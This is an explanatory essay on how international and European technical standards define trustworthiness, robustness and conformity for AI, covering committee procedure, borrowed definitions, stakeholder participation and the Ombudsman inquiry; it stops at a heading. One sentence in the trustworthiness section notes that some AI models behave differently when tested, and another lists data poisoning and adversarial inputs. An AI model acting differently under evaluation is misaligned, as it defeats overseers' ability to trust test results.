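# How technical standards define trustworthiness for AI, and whether conformity to them shows that a system is safe

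## What a technical standard is and what it means to conform to one

A technical standard is a document, approved by a recognised body, that sets out rules, guidance or characteristics for common use. Standards cover the size of shipping containers, the tests an electrical plug must pass and how a factory keeps its quality records. Following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

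Standards for artificial intelligence are newer, and the main international committee for them dates from 2017. Its documents define words such as "trustworthiness", "safety", "risk" and "robustness", and companies and regulators use these definitions when they manage AI. An organisation that meets one of these standards can sometimes get a certificate, which customers or officials may read as evidence that the organisation's AI systems are safe. The strength of that evidence depends on what the standard requires and what somebody checked.

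### The committees

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-governmental body based in Geneva. iTeh's catalogue page *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* puts its membership at more than 170 countries. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develops standards for electrical and electronic technology. The members of both are national standards bodies, which send experts to technical committees.

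Computing concerns both organisations, so they run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1. The procedural rules in the ISO/IEC *Directives, Part 1* (2026) allow each country one vote and one delegation there, even if it has two separate national bodies. JTC 1's subcommittee for AI, SC 42, runs its programme of AI standards and advises other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications. ISO lists the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) as SC 42's secretariat. By April 2026, SC 42 had 45 publications.

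CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, share a committee on AI, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, JTC 21 has to consider adopting documents from SC 42, and it also writes its own, mainly to support EU law. Much of its current work is on harmonised standards, which are written to support a particular EU law. The European Commission requested these ones for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports a decision to have a small drafting group finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be ready by the last quarter of 2026.

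CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC Welcome the European Commission’s Annual Union Work Programme 2026* (2026) describes the committee's purpose more broadly, saying that JTC 21 "works to ensure AI technologies are safe, transparent, and trustworthy". The committee can only publish documents, so any effect on safety has to come from what the documents contain and what people do with them.

### What counts as consensus

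Standards bodies work by consensus. The *Directives* use the definition in a 2004 ISO/IEC guide, which describes consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must also seek to take all parties' views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus need not imply unanimity, according to a note to the definition.

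ISO/IEC leave it entirely to the committee's leadership to apply this definition. The leaders decide case by case which interests are "concerned", and whether an objection comes from an important enough part of them to count as sustained opposition. If it doesn't, the leaders record the objection and carry on. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it but need not succeed, because sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". The objectors can appeal. If the leaders are unsure about a revised draft, they may accept a two-thirds vote as sufficient.

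A draft leaves the committee once it has consensus in this sense. The national bodies then vote on it in ballots, where the test of sustained opposition no longer applies. For an International Standard to pass, at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members (the countries that have signed up for active work on the committee) must be in favor, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted.

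Suppose 24 participating members vote, 17 for and 7 against. The draft meets the first condition, with 71% in favor, but fails because 29% of the votes are negative. It would pass with four more yes votes from countries outside the active membership, since 7 negative votes out of 28 is exactly a quarter.

A published standard is good evidence that enough national bodies accepted its text, but weaker evidence that the standard works. It goes through drafting, comments, replies and votes before publication, and none of these stages tests whether products made to the standard cause less harm than other products.

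### Requirements, guidance and types of document

The verbs in a standard show which parts are obligatory. European drafters use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation, "may" for a permission and "can" for a possibility, according to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026). The drafters also class each clause as normative (part of what the standard lays down) or informative (there to help the reader). A claim of conformity depends only on the requirements, so a company can ignore every "should" in a standard and still truthfully say that it conforms.

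ISO and IEC publish several types of document, and the type settles whether there can be any requirements at all. Three of them matter most for AI:

| Type | Can it contain requirements? | Vote needed to publish |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Yes | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes negative |
| Technical specification | Yes | Two-thirds of participating members voting |
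| Technical report | No | Simple majority of participating members voting |

A committee can choose a technical specification when the subject is still developing, or when a draft International Standard has failed its ballot. Two technical specifications may offer competing solutions to the same problem, as long as neither conflicts with an existing International Standard.

A technical report provides information, such as a survey of the state of the art. ISO/IEC require its text to contain "no requirements, recommendations or permissions". This rules out "should" as well as "shall", so a technical report isn't even guidance in the formal sense. The low threshold for publication makes sense because nobody has to obey the report.

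### Showing that something conforms

ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020), defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". Almost anything can be assessed, including a product, a process, a set of data, a person or an organisation. The standard does not define "conformity" itself, which in ordinary use means that the requirements are met. It also does not address "compliance", a term better kept for obedience to the law.

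The assessment can be first-party, second-party or third-party, depending on who carries it out. If a company that makes software for finding tumours in medical scans tests the software against a standard itself, or brings in an outside consultant who works under its control, the assessment is first-party. If a hospital tests the software before buying it, the assessment is second-party, because the hospital has a user's interest in the result. Assessments by regulators who protect consumers are also second-party. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the maker and has no user's interest in the result. Independence here means freedom from another's control or authority, and the definition does not specify who pays the assessor.

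Certification is a third party's statement that something has met the specified requirements. When the maker issues the statement, it is called a declaration. Accreditation is an authoritative body's statement that an assessor is competent and impartial and works consistently. Each statement has a scope, which is the range of objects or characteristics it covers. ISO/IEC 17000 warns that the assurance a statement conveys does not "of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

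The terms verification and validation can also cause confusion. In engineering, verification usually means confirming by objective evidence that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation means confirming that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. If the specification for the tumour software requires it to flag 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of scans, verification checks whether it does. If a clinic then wants to use the software on much younger patients, whose scans look different, validation checks whether it meets that clinic's needs. The clinic may learn very little about this from the 95% figure.

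ISO/IEC 17000 defines verification and validation differently. Verification confirms the "truthfulness" of a claim about the past, and validation confirms the "plausibility" of a claim about future use. ISO and IEC published it in May 2020, the same month as their report on AI that uses the engineering definitions. Anyone who reads that a system "has been validated" therefore needs to know which definition the writer used.

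### A sample document: ISO/IEC TR 24028

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), or TR 24028, is a technical report from the committee SC 42. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the same text, without changes, as an Indian Standard, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). TR 24028 is the best-known early source of the standards vocabulary for AI, and it covers a lot of ground without setting any requirements.

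It opens with 49 definitions, including trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". It then surveys existing frameworks, covering standards for software quality and data quality, the general risk management method in ISO 31000, and hardware that shields a model from tampering. It also describes where these frameworks fit AI poorly. For example, the existing data quality standard lists 15 characteristics, but bias in the data used to develop an AI system is not one of them.

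The drafters list nine stakeholder roles, from the people who supply training data to society at large, and they deliberately include people who may not know that the system exists. They admit that there was no clear consensus on how to classify stakeholders. They also think the general term "trustworthy AI" is not enough, and want writers to specify who trusts whom, and in what aspects of development and use.

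The clause on vulnerabilities in TR 24028 lists ways AI systems go wrong. Attackers can poison the training data, copy a model by querying it many times, or alter an input slightly so that the model misreads it (a doctored traffic sign is the standard example). The clause also covers bias, opaque or unpredictable behaviour, faulty specifications, hardware faults and misuse by people. TR 24028 describes an arms race over altered inputs, in which new defences often become useless within weeks.

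The longest clause deals with mitigations, such as transparency, explanations of a model's output, human control points, privacy techniques and testing. To judge whether an AI system is good enough, the drafters suggest comparing it with the humans who now do the task. They conclude that the system is no worse if its statistics are no worse than "a defined threshold value", but they leave others to set that value.

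The whole text shows this restraint. The scope clause puts the specification of levels of trustworthiness "out of the scope of this document", so the document sets no grade or pass mark. The clause for normative references is empty. Smith's *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* explains that a normative reference is a requirement that makes a second standard indispensable to the first, so an empty list means that the document brings in no obligations this way. Most of the advice is worded with "can"; for example, filtering the training data "can help" against poisoning. The clause on frameworks contains a "shall", but it is part of a paraphrase of the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment.

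TR 24028 states its most important limit in its conclusions, where it says that "quantifiable measurements of quality" and repeatable models of process that could help to build trust in AI "are yet to be established". The surrounding lines are firmer and call it "essential" to apply existing and emerging methods to make systems robust "to the level specified", but TR 24028 specifies no such level. In 2020, the committee had a vocabulary and a list of known problems, but no established measurements.

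That was before the present generation of AI systems. Testing has improved a lot since, but it isn't clear that it meets the needs of standards. In February 2026, Bisconti and Galisai still called evaluation practice immature. They argue that benchmarks often reward surface pattern matching, and that a small change in the data can cause a large drop in performance. A test in a standard also has to give similar results when independent laboratories run it, which is hard to achieve when a model can answer the same input differently on each run.

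SC 42 has not replaced the report. ISO's catalogue still showed the first edition as current in June 2026, and in September ANSI's web shop marked ISO/IEC's 2020 edition "Most recent". (The catalogue gives the document's status as "International Standard published", but this is a stock label. The document is a Technical Report, as the same page shows higher up.) The rules don't require a rewrite either. Under the 2026 *Directives*, a committee must review a first edition within five years, but it can then confirm the text unchanged any number of times, for up to 12 years each time.

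Nobody can therefore conform to TR 24028, because conformity means fulfilling requirements and it contains none. A company can read it and work through its list of vulnerabilities, which may be worth doing, but an assessor would have nothing to certify. A buyer could write a contract under which the supplier "shall" address every vulnerability on the list, but the supplier would then be conforming to the contract, not to TR 24028.

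The dispute over whether conformity shows safety therefore concerns other documents that use the same vocabulary, chiefly four. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* summarises EN 18286:2026 as setting requirements for quality management at AI providers. The other two, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the first part, on logging, of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), are JTC 21 drafts from May 2026.

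## How committees write definitions, who takes part and how the wording spreads

Most of the definitions in an AI standard come from older standards, including many that have nothing to do with AI. Drafters copy a definition into a new document, sometimes changing a few words. Other committees then copy it from there, so the wording spreads much further than the discussion that produced it. ISO and IEC encourage this reuse because defining the same word differently in two standards causes trouble for anyone who has to follow both.

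### From proposal to published text

ISO and IEC projects move through fixed stages, starting with a proposal for a new work item, usually from a national body. The committee's participating members vote on whether to take it up, and several of them must commit to providing experts. A working group of these experts writes a working draft, and the full committee comments on one or more committee drafts until its leaders judge that it has reached consensus. The text then becomes a Draft International Standard, or DIS, and goes to the national bodies for the ballot with the two-thirds and one-quarter thresholds. If they approve it, ISO and IEC can publish it unless technical changes follow, in which case the national bodies vote once more on a final draft.

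Experts draft the text, and national bodies vote on it. Each national body works out its position in a domestic "mirror committee", whose members come from the companies, agencies, universities and associations that have joined it.

This process takes time. For example, ISO registered the draft standard for AI system logging on 17 September 2025, left two months for translation and scheduled a three-month ballot from 18 November, according to CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

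European standards go through a public enquiry, then a formal vote of the national members, then ratification, as CEN and CENELEC explain in an annex to a European Commission letter of February 2026. In October 2025, the technical board above JTC 21 allowed the committee to skip the formal vote whenever the enquiry vote is positive. The formal vote is normally when national bodies see how the drafters dealt with their comments. Without it, a country that voted yes at the enquiry cannot vote again to reject the revisions.

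Some experts in JTC 21's working groups raised concerns, and the chair wrote an implementation plan in response. Skipping a vote is an understandable way to speed up late standards, but it means that members have approved only the enquiry draft, and the published wording may differ from it.

### The rules for definitions

Under Part 2 of the ISO/IEC *Directives*, which covers drafting, a committee should check whether an existing standard already has a suitable definition before writing its own. ISO and IEC keep online terminology databases for this purpose. A committee that borrows a definition names the source under the entry and, if it changes anything, adds the word "modified" and describes the change.

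A definition must also be able to replace its term in a sentence. One ISO/IEC vocabulary defines "accountable" as "answerable for actions, decisions, and performance", so "the operator is accountable" can become "the operator is answerable for actions, decisions, and performance".

A definition is not allowed to contain a requirement, so it can't set a pass mark. This makes agreement easier, because two countries can accept the same definition of "robustness" while disagreeing about how much robustness a medical device needs.

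That vocabulary is ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a technical specification usually cited as TS 5723. It has 21 entries for characteristics of trustworthiness, such as accuracy, privacy and reliability, and 20 of them name a source. Of those 20, the drafters copied six unchanged, changed only labels or notes in nine, and changed the definition itself in five.

The 20 borrowed definitions come from 15 standards. The definition of accuracy comes from a standard on describing locations in geographic databases for transport. One of the two definitions of resilience comes from a standard on sustainability in buildings, and one of the two definitions of transparency comes from a standard on the carbon footprint of printed products. That definition of transparency, "open, comprehensive, accessible, clear and understandable presentation of information", may suit AI well enough, but its drafters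 were writing about how printing companies report their emissions. Their subject gave them no reason to consider a neural network whose developers can't fully explain its output.

TS 5723 gives two definitions for each of five terms. "Integrity", for instance, can mean that nobody has altered the data without authorisation, or that a system is accurate and complete. A supplier who promises integrity "as defined in TS 5723" has not specified which of these the customer will get.

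Three of the five reworded definitions show how much a small edit can do:

| Term | Source | What changed in TS 5723 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability | ISO/IEC 22989, on AI terms | "An AI system" became "a system" | The definition covers all information technology |
| Privacy | ISO/IEC 2382, on IT terms | The drafters cut a condition about undue or illegal gathering and use of data | Any intrusion into private life counts, whether or not data is involved |
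| Robustness | ISO/IEC 22989 | "Any" circumstances became "a variety of" circumstances | A system can fail in some circumstances and still be robust |

The other two are reliability, whose definition changed only trivially, and safety, which was redefined from an "expectation" about a system to a "property" of it.

### How the definition of trustworthiness spread

ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) traces the definition of trustworthiness in TR 24028 to an advisory group that looked at trustworthiness across information technology, not just in AI, in 2018 and 2019.

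The group held seven online meetings between December 2018 and September 2019, with an average attendance of a little over 20. It also met for two days in July 2019, with 17 people in the room and seven online. It began with an inventory of existing work on trustworthiness. Two calls for contributions brought in more material, which a task force of eight people reviewed. The group then sorted the contributions, looked for shared elements and proposed a common definition: "Trustworthiness corresponds to the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way."

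Later documents dropped the first four words of this sentence so that the rest could replace the word "trustworthiness" in another sentence. The remaining wording has barely changed since.

The group also asked other committees how much their fields dealt with trust, and compiled the answers into what it called a heat map. It recommended that all JTC 1 subgroups review its terminology and adopt it as guidance. At its plenary in November 2019, JTC 1 disbanded the group and created a permanent successor, working group 13.

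Collecting what many committees already say and keeping what they share is a good way to find wording that few people will reject. But JTC 1's history of the project mentions no trial of the definition, such as having several assessors apply it to the same products to see whether they agreed.

The phrase reached AI in May 2020, when SC 42 used it as a working definition in TR 24028. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the report in January 2022, reprinting its text behind a one-page national foreword, under which "International Standard" is to be read as "Indian Standard". The cover also calls it an Indian Standard, so a reader who sees only the cover could easily mistake it for a document that sets requirements.

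Later in 2022 the definition appeared in two more documents. ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's main standard for AI terms, gives it with only trivial differences. TS 5723, from working group 13, lists it first. It is one of the few entries there with no source note, presumably because JTC 1 was quoting its own definition.

By the end of 2022, four documents from two international committees and one national body contained nearly the same sentence. All four go back to one proposal by a group of a few dozen people, so they are not four independent judgments that the definition is right. Some of those people stayed involved. François Coallier, for example, was on the task force that reviewed the contributions in 2019 and later edited TS 5723.

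Working group 13 has since grown. In October 2026 it had 124 registered members from 20 countries, 11 of them in Europe. Kenya was the only African country, and none was in Latin America. The group also exchanges representatives with SC 42, and the European Commission has two liaison representatives in it.

Its main project is ISO/IEC 31303, *Trustworthiness – Overview and concepts*, which was at the Draft International Standard (DIS) ballot in October 2026. The group made this its priority in March 2024, hoping to improve shared understanding and align its other projects. It cancelled work on a reference architecture for trustworthiness to wait for the result. In 2026 it also set up a subgroup to look for gaps between its projects' vocabularies, and another to find out whether anyone needs guidelines for putting trustworthiness into practice.

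JTC 1 had a definition of trustworthiness in 2019, but seven years later the document that is supposed to explain the concepts behind it was still a draft. The DIS ballot could fail, or bring comments that change the text. The group would have to deal with either outcome while looking for a new convenor, as the present one announced his resignation shortly before the September 2026 meeting.

According to CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, SC 42 planned in late 2025 to amend its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, with terms for agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. Documents that copied definitions from the 2022 edition will keep the old wording until their own committees revise them.

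### One changed word in "robustness"

ISO/IEC 22989 defines robustness as the "ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". TS 5723 cites this definition as its source and replaces "any" with "a variety of".

To show the difference in symbols, let *C* be the set of all circumstances a system might encounter, *P*(*c*) its performance in circumstance *c*, and *L* the performance level the system is supposed to maintain.

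- **ISO/IEC 22989:** *P*(*c*) ≥ *L* for every *c* in *C*.
- **TS 5723:** *P*(*c*) ≥ *L* for every *c* in some varied subset *V* of *C*.

Suppose a hypothetical system detects pedestrians for a fleet of self-driving cars. Its developers test it in 200 combinations of weather, light and road surface. It detects at least 99% of pedestrians in 199 of them, but 40% in the other, which combines low sun with a wet road.

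A system that works in 199 combinations of conditions but fails in one isn't robust under the ISO/IEC 22989 definition, which covers all circumstances. It is robust under the TS 5723 definition, which requires only a variety of circumstances, since 199 combinations are surely a variety. It would arguably still meet the TS 5723 definition if it failed in 50 combinations.

An average would also hide the problem. Suppose that low sun on a wet road occurs on one trip in 10,000, that each trip involves about the same number of pedestrians, and that the system detects exactly 99% of them on all other trips. The overall detection rate is then 0.9999 × 99% + 0.0001 × 40%, or about 98.99%. But a fleet that makes 50,000 trips a day will encounter low sun on a wet road about five times daily, and each time the system will miss most of the pedestrians.

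There is a reasonable case for the change. No system maintains its performance under literally any circumstances, since these include fire, flood and a cut power cable. No test could prove that a system does, either, because a laboratory can try only finitely many conditions. If JTC 1 had kept "any", the term "robustness" would have applied to nothing. This would have been a particular problem because the vocabulary lists robustness among the characteristics of trustworthiness and defines trustworthiness as something verifiable.

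The new wording has the opposite problem, because almost any working system satisfies it. Nobody has to say which circumstances make up the variety or who chooses them, so a developer can choose them after seeing the results. A claim of robustness under "a variety of" circumstances is therefore easy to support and very hard to refute, whereas a tester can refute a claim about "any" circumstances but never prove it.

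Neither version is much use for judging a system until somebody lists the circumstances and sets the level of performance. A laboratory can check a claim such as "detects at least 99% of pedestrians in each of these 200 conditions", and the pedestrian system would fail that check. The European Commission wants something similar from harmonised standards. Under the review checklist described in its February 2026 letter, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible, so "a variety of circumstances" would not pass unless the standard listed them.

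ISO/IEC followed the rules here. The source note in TS 5723 shows readers exactly which word changed, but it doesn't give a reason. If a third document copies the definition from TS 5723 without changes, its own source note will name TS 5723 and won't mention that the original said "any". The US standards agency NIST, for example, has borrowed the looser version.

### Who takes part

The word "consensus" suggests that the people affected by a standard have agreed to it. How true this is depends on who joins the committees, which is hard to find out.

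Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) is the best-known attempt to work out who sits on an AI standards committee, in this case JTC 21. The group campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. JTC 21 doesn't publish its membership, so the researchers identified 143 members themselves and sorted them by the interests they represent. Euronews (2025) reported that 55% of these came from companies or consultancies. The group put academia at 16% and civil society at 9%.

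The count is incomplete. In January 2025, the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) said that the official list, which the Commission can see, had more than 200 experts. If the true number was 200, CEO missed 57 of them. The 55% that CEO found working for companies or consultancies is about 79 people. If none of the missing 57 did, the real share would be about 40%, and if they all did, it would be 68%. People with a public profile in the industry may also have been easier to identify, which would push CEO's figure up.

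The Commission acknowledged at the time that industry made up the majority of participants and called this "a functional feature of standards which are highly technical".

The European Commission's account had changed a year later. In the February 2026 letter, it cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. In the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The letter doesn't give the number of respondents. The questionnaire's categories also differ from Corporate Europe Observatory's. A self-employed consultant might tick "independent" in the questionnaire but count as a consultancy in the Observatory's figures, so both reported majorities could be accurate. Neither figure is good enough to settle who makes up the majority, and the Commission says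 it holds no official statistics.

Headcounts are also a rough guide to influence, since the national bodies cast the votes. Corporate Europe Observatory looked at three national bodies and found, according to Euronews, that corporate experts made up 56% of the AI committee in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands. These figures cover bodies that vote, though three countries are a small sample.

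Some evidence suggests that small firms, unions and consumer groups have more than a token presence in JTC 21. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for the drafts on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness task group, and ANEC, a European consumer association, has experts in every working group. The Commission also says that far more experts in law and fundamental rights take part than in other product safety work.

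Money and time limit what such groups can do. Taking part means years of meetings and drafts, which a large company can make part of an employee's job. Some national bodies also charge for a seat on their committees. The EU gives a total of about €4.2 million a year to Small Business Standards, ANEC, the trade union confederation and the environmental coalition ECOS, but this has to cover all their standards work, from toys to construction products. According to the Commission, ECOS appears to be monitoring the AI work without joining the technical discussions.

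Civil society seems even weaker at the international level. When SC 42 met in Sydney in October 2025, none of the contributors to JTC 21's inclusiveness newsletter could attend, so they wrote their report from the meeting documents. This matters in Europe too, because CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards, including their definitions.

The main argument for industry's large share is that companies have the expertise. They build the systems, know which tests are feasible and will have to apply the standard. A committee without them might write requirements that nobody can carry out. This argument is convincing for questions such as how a log file should record events, but less so for how much bias is acceptable in a system that screens job applicants. Technical knowledge helps to measure that bias but doesn't determine how much of it applicants should have to put up with.

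Bram Vranken, a researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory, makes this objection in the group's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), pointing out that standards are now being used for the first time to implement requirements on fundamental rights, fairness and bias. The academic article *Standardised bias?* describes a dilemma that some commentators see here. Standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to answer such questions themselves, but it may be impossible to reach consensus among people whose interests conflict.

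### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It said the Commission was not ensuring a transparent, inclusive and accountable process. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open up minutes and working documents.

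CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so the inquiry could only concern the Commission's supervision of them. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened it on 26 September 2025 with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, which put 13 questions to the Commission. She was particularly interested in the Commission's statement about the standards bodies, in its January 2025 answers, that it was "not responsible for the content they produce" or for their methods. That statement was hard to reconcile with the EU Court of Justice's 2016 ruling in *James Elliott Construction* that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

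The Commission replied that the quotation was incomplete, since it had also mentioned its power to review finished standards and refuse to endorse them. It accepted the duty to monitor and said that seven of its officials had registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the AI Act. These observers attend meetings and explain the law, but do not vote or draft. The Commission added that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025 and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were.

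The Commission rejected treating JTC 21 like one of its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that such a rule would exclude companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of their knowledge. That is a fair objection to a conflict-of-interest rule, but it doesn't apply to the request for disclosure, because experts can keep drafting when their employers are publicly known. On disclosure, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

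In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026), Anjinho thanked the Commission for clarifying its role but wrote that important issues remained, especially public access to agendas, minutes and the list of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

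Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to bring in more of civil society. In a series of suggestions, she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

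The Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission, but she did not find that JTC 21's membership was balanced. She would have had little reason to make her suggestions if the process were already open enough. The suggestions aren't binding, so any change depends on what the Commission and the standards bodies choose to do.

### Confidential drafts and paid texts

Outsiders will struggle to find out why a definition is worded as it is, because the drafts are confidential and the finished standards usually cost money.

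CEN and CENELEC's internal rules say that working documents should not leave the bodies that cooperate in their work. Their code of conduct says that participants who use meeting information that isn't in the official minutes may not reveal another participant's identity or affiliation without consent. Even the internal platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations in May 2025, the Commission said it had no documents showing them.

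Confidentiality may help experts speak more freely and compromise more readily, because nobody will quote them. But it also means the public can't tell whether a change of wording fixed a technical problem or suited somebody's product.

The standards bodies reply that anyone can take part by joining their national committee, which gives them access to the documents, or by commenting during the public enquiry. CEN and CENELEC also point to JTC 21's website and its inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers, and say they have done more to inform the public about AI than is usual for other standards. CEN also reports to the Commission on transparency and participation, although much of the data in its 2025 report comes from a survey of its own members.

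A person with a good technical objection may well get the text changed during the public enquiry, although by then the drafters have settled the structure and most of the terms. Joining a national committee gives earlier access, but members have to keep the documents confidential.

Access to finished standards has changed more, because of a court case. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell the texts. On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled for the two groups. It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people must be able to find out what the law says, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

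The Commission reads the judgment as covering a standard only once the EU's Official Journal has cited it, because the standard has no legal effect before then. Under this reading, drafts, minutes and membership lists stay closed, and the Commission says it must refuse access to them to protect CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Anjinho pointed out in her April letter that the Court took no position on whether the public interest extends to such documents. When the Commission wrote in February 2026, the Journal had not cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act, so the judgment did not yet give access to any of them. The judgment also does not cover international standards that play no part in EU law.

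ISO and IEC publish definitions in free online databases, and the free preview of TS 5723 includes its main entries, but requirements and test methods are usually behind the paywall. This may be partly why definitions spread so widely. Anyone writing a policy or a contract can copy the definition of "robustness" for free, but may have to pay to read what a standard requires companies to do about it.

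The Commission proposed a new regulation in October 2026 to change the standards system, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). European and national standards bodies would have stronger duties to ensure that small companies, civil society, academia and public authorities can take part effectively, and would face new transparency requirements. Dedicated repositories would give free access to standards developed under EU law, in line with the Court's rulings.

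The same proposal is meant to speed up the development of standards. It would set clearer deadlines, allow interim documents to support conformity, and make more use of technical specifications from outside the European standards bodies. The Commission estimates that the average time to develop a standard would fall from six years to four.

These aims conflict to some extent. A shorter schedule hurts a trade union or consumer group with two experts more than a company with a standards department, because the smaller team needs time to read a draft, consult its members and write comments. Specifications from outside bodies would also bring in wording from groups whose membership may be no more balanced than JTC 21's. The new participation duties might make up for this, depending on details that may still change, since the European Parliament and the Council have yet to examine the proposal.

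*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the consumer groups ANEC and BEUC, calls for a system in which lawmakers delegate no lawmaking to standards bodies and in which societal groups "are not only present but can have an impact". The legislature itself would then have to decide how much bias or risk is acceptable, and the committees would work out how to measure it.

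## Trustworthiness as meeting expectations in a verifiable way

The standards define trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". This definition names no property that a system must have, so it can apply to a bank, a database or a chatbot. That breadth is useful in a definition meant for all of information technology. But the definition doesn't specify whose expectations count, whether they have to be reasonable or what an assessor should check.

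### Whose expectations, and how many of them

"Ability" covers what a system can do, which may differ from what it will do. *Relativistic conceptions of trustworthiness* (Smart, Hall and Boniface, 2022) describes trustworthiness at its most general as a disposition to do what one is trusted to do. A courier who could deliver a parcel by 8 pm but usually doesn't has the ability but lacks the disposition. The difference matters much more for AI models than for simple products such as kettles, because some models behave differently when tested, and the test may show only what they are able to do.

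TR 24028 defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, is affected by it, or believes they are. This includes users and operators, but also competitors and attackers. It notes that the term extends beyond people with "needs or expectations" of a system, since expectations imply some foreknowledge of it. This causes a problem for the definition of trustworthiness. If a company scores tenants for landlords, a tenant who has never heard of the scoring is a stakeholder but has no expectations for the system to meet.

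TR 24028 doesn't define "expectation", which can mean a prediction or a demand. Passengers on a bad railway line expect the train to be late, because it usually is, but they also expect it to be on time, because the railway has published a timetable. A late train meets their prediction but not their demand. The standards' definition also doesn't limit which expectations count. Smart and colleagues count only those that people form when they try to place their trust in someone, so you don't become untrustworthy by being good at maths when a prejudiced person expects you to be bad at it.

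It also doesn't say how many stakeholders a system has to satisfy. Let *S* be the set of stakeholders and *E*(*s*) the expectations of stakeholder *s*. There are at least two readings:

- **Strict:** the system meets every expectation in *E*(*s*), for every *s* in *S*.
- **Lax:** the system meets every expectation in *E*(*s*), for at least one *s* in *S* who has some.

Even the strict reading, though very demanding, gives the tenant no protection. His set of expectations, *E*(*s*), is empty, so the system automatically meets every expectation in it.

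### What verification leaves out

Under TR 24028's definition of verification, trustworthiness is the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a way that lets someone confirm that the system fulfils specified requirements. Verification therefore shows only that the system meets the written requirements, not that it meets the expectations stakeholders have in mind.

Suppose an employer buys a tool that ranks job applications. The specification requires it to agree with the recruiters' past rankings at least 90% of the time, and a laboratory confirms that it does. An applicant expects the tool to judge her on her qualifications, but the specification doesn't require this. If the recruiters used to mark people down for career breaks, the tool can pass the test by doing the same, and so meet its requirements without meeting her expectation.

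TR 24028 traces most product failures to the specification phase. A first mismatch arises when people write down what they have in mind and developers interpret the text. Machine learning adds further mismatch because training derives the final algorithm from data. TR 24028 concludes that a specification needs requirements that someone can verify and validate. That is good advice, but it assumes that somebody already knows what stakeholders expect. Singh and Mayer, in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, point out that stakeholders generally can't express what they need and value, and may not know. They recommend refining a system repeatedly to keep it in line with those needs.

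Validation would narrow the gap. The notes in TR 24028 sum up verification as "The system was built right" and validation as "The right system was built". But validation also checks a system against requirements, in this case those for a specific intended use, and the intended use normally comes from the information supplied with the product. Validation would therefore normally cover the applicant's expectation only if that information included it.

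A system that nobody has ever checked can also satisfy the definition, because "verifiable" means only that somebody could check it. A buyer who reads that a product is trustworthy in the standards' sense should therefore ask who checked it and against which requirements.

### The lists of characteristics

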